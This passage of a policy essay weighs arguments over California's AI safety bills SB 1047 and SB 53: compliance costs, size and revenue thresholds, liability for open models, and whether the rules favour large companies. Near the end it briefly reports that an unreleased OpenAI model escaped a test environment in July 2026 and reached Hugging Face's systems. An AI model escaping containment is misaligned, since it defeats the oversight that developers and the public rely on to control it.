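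This is a sensible reply, but it concedes part of the original claim, because a homeowner pays for insurance whether or not there is a fire. It also addresses the cost but not the incentives. In the second debate, Ball imagined an ambitious prosecutor bringing a novel case after a cyberattack, with poor evidence of the AI's role, and a single judge setting the standard for the whole country. A developer worried about that might hold back a harmless model. Calvin accepted that the courts would have to work out what reasonable care means for AI, but said this uncertainty already existed under ordinary negligence law.

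### A first step towards what

Calvin thought many opponents of SB 1047 had few objections to its text. He told 80,000 Hours that they feared it was "the first step to shutting down AI development", or that other states would copy California, so they wanted to "slam the door shut".

They had some reason to expect more regulation. Calvin called the bill an "initial step" in the second debate. When Rodriguez asked whether he was spending political capital too early, he said that political strength is more like a muscle that grows with use, and that the campaign had won allies, such as SEIU, that would still be there next time. He cited Wiener's bill to make car break-ins easier to prosecute, which had taken at least three attempts. In her May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called the California and New York laws "obviously first steps" and said their real value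 was in building states' capacity to regulate quickly if the federal government doesn't act.

In the second debate, Ball objected that regulating AI models at all is like being "a little bit pregnant". He argued that even a small step puts the country under a different kind of regime, which he expected interest groups to expand. Calvin thought refusing small steps was more dangerous. He said that if lawmakers did nothing until something frightening happened, a few national security officials might write the rules in a hurry, and the result could look like the Patriot Act or even "shut everything down". Someone who secretly wanted a shutdown would have little reason to warn the industry about this, though the warning is also a convenient one for a lobbyist to give.

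The critics are therefore right that SB 1047 was a first step, but later steps have not moved towards halting AI development. SB 53's requirements for developers are lighter than SB 1047's, and none of its main duties requires a company to stop training a model or to get permission before training one. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change which developers the law covers. Lawmakers removed that power, according to a California State Assembly staff analysis, and instead asked the state's technology department to send them annual recommendations. The legislature would have to vote to extend SB 53 to more companies.

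## Whether the rules favour large companies

The capture claim depends on the fixed costs of compliance, which burden small companies more than large ones. If these costs are high enough, smaller rivals give up or never start, and the incumbents keep customers they would otherwise have lost. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August 2024, a16z (2024) argued that big software companies already employ lawyers for compliance work, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

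That could be true of plenty of laws. Calvin's main reply is that SB 1047 didn't apply to small companies in the first place.

### The size limits in SB 1047

Luisa Rodriguez put the capture objection to Calvin in his August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, without attributing it to any particular critic. Calvin said that criticisms like this had led Wiener to narrow the bill. The narrowed bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Calvin said that anyone spending that much could afford safety testing and was "not like a mom-and-pop corner store". No model at the time met both conditions.

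Midha complained in June that nobody knew what counted towards the $100 million. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counts only computing power, priced at average cloud rates when training starts, so salaries and data costs are excluded.

Midha and a16z also expected the bill to cover more small companies every year, because computing keeps getting cheaper. This is a good objection to a limit that counts only FLOP. Calvin agreed, and in his second debate with Ball he credited people on Twitter with pressing the point. The bill's $100 million limit answers most of the objection, because as computing gets cheaper, a company has to train a bigger model before it spends that much. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP figure, but the dollar limit would have stayed and risen with inflation.

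In its letter, a16z called the dollar limit "largely meaningless," arguing that even young AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. It cited several startups that had raised more than that from investors. But a startup that raises $150 million also has to pay its staff and may train several models, so the amount it raises is weak evidence of what any one model costs.

Calvin thought compliance would cost "single-digit percents of the cost of training the model", an informal estimate based on conversations with people who knew what the work involved. At 5 percent (my example, not Calvin's), a developer that spends $100 million training a model would pay another $5 million to comply. A startup that trains a $20 million model would pay nothing, because the bill doesn't cover it.

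However, expressing the compliance cost as a percentage assumes that it grows with the model, while the capture argument is about fixed costs. If compliance costs $5 million whatever the size of the model, it adds 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.5 percent to that of a $1 billion one. So the capture argument still holds in a smaller form, because the bill could have put a newcomer just big enough to be covered at a disadvantage to Google. Such a company may be the only kind with a chance of catching Google, though it isn't the struggling startup described in a16z's letter.

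### The claim that founders would go to prison

Midha warned that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. The warning had some basis in June 2024, when the bill still required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Calvin answered that perjury means lying on purpose, not making an innocent mistake, and that the bill was aimed at very large companies.

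The a16z letter said this reasoning was too hasty. Officers would have had to swear to things as uncertain as the size of a catastrophe their model might cause, and might have worried that a prosecutor would later use any omission against them. That is a fair complaint about the drafting, but an officer who gives an honest estimate and calls it an estimate hasn't lied.

Lawmakers had removed the perjury clause by the time Calvin spoke to 80,000 Hours on 19 August. The final bill still required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury. The talk of sending startup founders to prison, which Calvin called "pretty wild and inflammatory", was an exaggeration in June and false by late August.

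### Startups that build on other companies' models

Calvin took another objection more seriously and said that people made it in good faith. Many startups adapt an open model, such as Meta's Llama, instead of training a large model themselves. If the law makes Meta responsible for what other people do with Llama, Meta may stop releasing it. Those startups would then have to buy access to closed models, which would strengthen the incumbents that sell them, even though the bill never mentioned startups.

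Calvin replied that the bill covered no existing version of Llama, so startups could go on building on those versions "forever", and he expected the best open model costing under $100 million to improve a lot each year. He also stressed that the bill required reasonable care and did not make Meta pay for every harm. He gave the example of a future Llama that Meta's own tests show could easily be used to attack critical infrastructure. If Meta added a safeguard, someone removed it for very little money, and a catastrophe followed, Calvin didn't think Meta should be able to say it had no responsibility.

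I find this persuasive about the dangerous model, but less so about the startups. A startup that competes with OpenAI may need the best open model available, even if that model cost more than $100 million to train. And Meta's lawyers would have to guess what a court, possibly years later, will consider reasonable.

The bill's rule on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, made this harder. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took over the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Below that, Calvin and his interviewers all took the responsibility to stay with the original developer. (The final text is muddled here. Read literally, its definition of a "covered model derivative" leaves out fine-tuned copies that cost less than $10 million, which looks like a drafting slip.)

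Nathan Labenz, who hosted the second debate on The Cognitive Revolution, supported the bill but thought the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was too high. Most fine-tuning costs very little, sometimes $5 or $100, so Meta would have remained responsible for nearly all of it. Ball made the same point about the next version of Llama. The rule protected startups from the bill's duties by leaving those duties with Meta, which gave Meta another reason not to release its models.

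Ball suggested that Meta might exclude Californians from using its next model. Calvin pointed out that the bill also applied to companies with headquarters in California, so Meta would have to leave Menlo Park as well, and Ball immediately conceded the point. But Meta could also have stayed there and stopped releasing its largest models, and Calvin's point does not rule that out.

A technical fix may be possible. Dan Hendrycks and others have worked on training models so that users can't easily remove their safeguards. Calvin and Ball both liked the idea, and Ball said it would make "reasonable care" much easier to define. He also noted that the method seemed to make models slightly less capable, and in 2024 the research was at an early stage.

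### What SB 53 asks of smaller companies

SB 53 has a different set of limits. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting any companies that control it or that it controls. Everyone else can ignore the law's duties on developers. The two groups it does cover have rather different obligations:

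| | Frontier developer below the revenue limit | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous reporting channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
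| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A startup could probably fit them on one page. The highest penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, which is too little to ruin the company.

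An earlier version of the bill set the revenue limit at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), but legislators raised it during the negotiations. This late amendment exempted companies with $300 million in revenue, for example, from the heavier duties, which is hard to explain if the purpose was to burden smaller rivals.

SB 53 has no minimum training cost, though, so the old objection about cheaper computing applies better to it than to the final version of SB 1047. More companies will pass 10^26 FLOP as prices fall, but most will have only the lighter duties until their revenue grows, unless the legislature changes the limits. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care and its penalties for harm that a model causes. That removes most of the reason to fear that the law would lead Meta to stop releasing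 open models.

Ball had described another kind of capture in the second debate. He worried that officials who know less than the companies would write vague guidance, the companies would comply only on paper, and everyone would become complacent. He was talking about SB 1047, but the worry fits SB 53 fairly well, since large developers write their own safety frameworks and the law sets no particular standard for them to meet. Rules like these favour large companies by requiring little of them, even if nobody is shut out.

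SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short to learn much about its effect on competition. Useful evidence would be startups saying they stayed below 10^26 FLOP, or avoided California, because of the law.

### Which companies supported the bills

Most of the incumbents, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, which counts against the charge that these bills were meant to benefit them. Calvin recalled "tons and tons" of posts in May 2024 in which people claimed that OpenAI was behind the bill. He said that after OpenAI came out against it in August, he didn't see any of those people admit they were wrong.

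That is a good answer to anyone who thought OpenAI had arranged the bill, but a weaker one to Midha, who could say that the bill would help large companies whether or not they realised it. Calvin can't entirely rule that out, because he told 80,000 Hours that AI companies were judging their own long-term interests poorly. Still, these companies pay people to work out how a law will affect them and their competitors, so it would be odd for three of them to mistake a law that helps them for one that hurts them.

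Anthropic was friendlier to SB 1047. It began as neutral and offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. Calvin said lawmakers adopted "a good fraction" of its requests, including dropping a proposed new state regulator, which they did partly because California was short of money. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. So one large company did help shape the bill, as Midha had feared, though dropping the regulator reduced the burden on everyone the bill covered.

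Calvin thought Anthropic deserved credit for this and was taking the risks seriously. But he said it was "still a large company" and would have a large company's incentives.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while the industry's trade groups mostly opposed it. The committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further, although some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. The analysis gives no separate position for Google or Meta, but both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

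OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom to let companies sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or work with the federal government's AI testing centre, instead of meeting California's own safety requirements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI (2025) said this would avoid a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety.

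Calvin criticised the letter in October 2025, when he went public about OpenAI's subpoenas. OpenAI had already made both kinds of commitment, so its proposal would have excused it from much of the bill, while a competitor that had made neither would have had to follow California's rules in full. The proposal looks more like regulatory capture than anything in SB 53. The final law contains a much narrower version of it, which lets companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard at least as strict.

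### Sacks's case against Anthropic

Sacks has a better case when he talks about Anthropic. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already follow. Such a law costs Anthropic very little and costs a less careful competitor more. In 2024, Calvin said that when executives such as Mark Zuckerberg ask for regulation, they often mean "mandate for the rest of the industry what I am doing now". SB 53 comes uncomfortably close to that description, since Calvin himself says it writes the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

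But the competitors that would have to catch up are mostly other companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic praised the bill for exempting startups, which it said "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The law may give Anthropic a small advantage over a rival of similar size, but Sacks made a different charge when he blamed the company for damaging "the startup ecosystem".

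Sacks later described a more serious barrier, saying on 27 March 2026 that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell AI chips. Such a system could easily favour companies with good connections in Washington, but SB 53 contains nothing like it. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks, reports that he also acknowledged that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. If so, he and Anthropic mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is.

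Calvin does not appear to have replied directly to Sacks on regulatory capture. His remarks about Anthropic's incentives came more than a year before Sacks's October 2025 post.

Election spending gives Sacks some further support. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state AI safety bill, ran for Congress in 2026. Public First Action, a political group with ties to Anthropic, spent about $12 million to help him. Leading the Future, whose funders include a16z and OpenAI's president, spent about $8 million opposing him. Encode refuses corporate money, but politicians who support its kind of law now have help from people close to a very large AI company. However, OpenAI's president helped fund the opposition, so the race is poor evidence that the incumbents as a group want safety rules.

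OpenAI has since changed its position, and in late August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Alex Goryachev (2026), it wanted the law to cover monitoring during training and include stronger cybersecurity rules, after one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment in July and reached Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Calvin called OpenAI's post a good clarification, but places his comment under the heading "Not everyone is applauding".

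This makes Calvin's 2024 argument, which relied on OpenAI's opposition, less useful to him now. Lehane also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and he described open-source models, many of them Chinese, as a threat only months behind the leading closed ones. Those models are also OpenAI's cheapest competitors, which could make readers suspicious of his warning. Monitoring a model throughout training would probably cost a startup far more than publishing a one-page report, so the burden on startups depends heavily on whether legislators keep the $500 million limit if they add a monitoring requirement.
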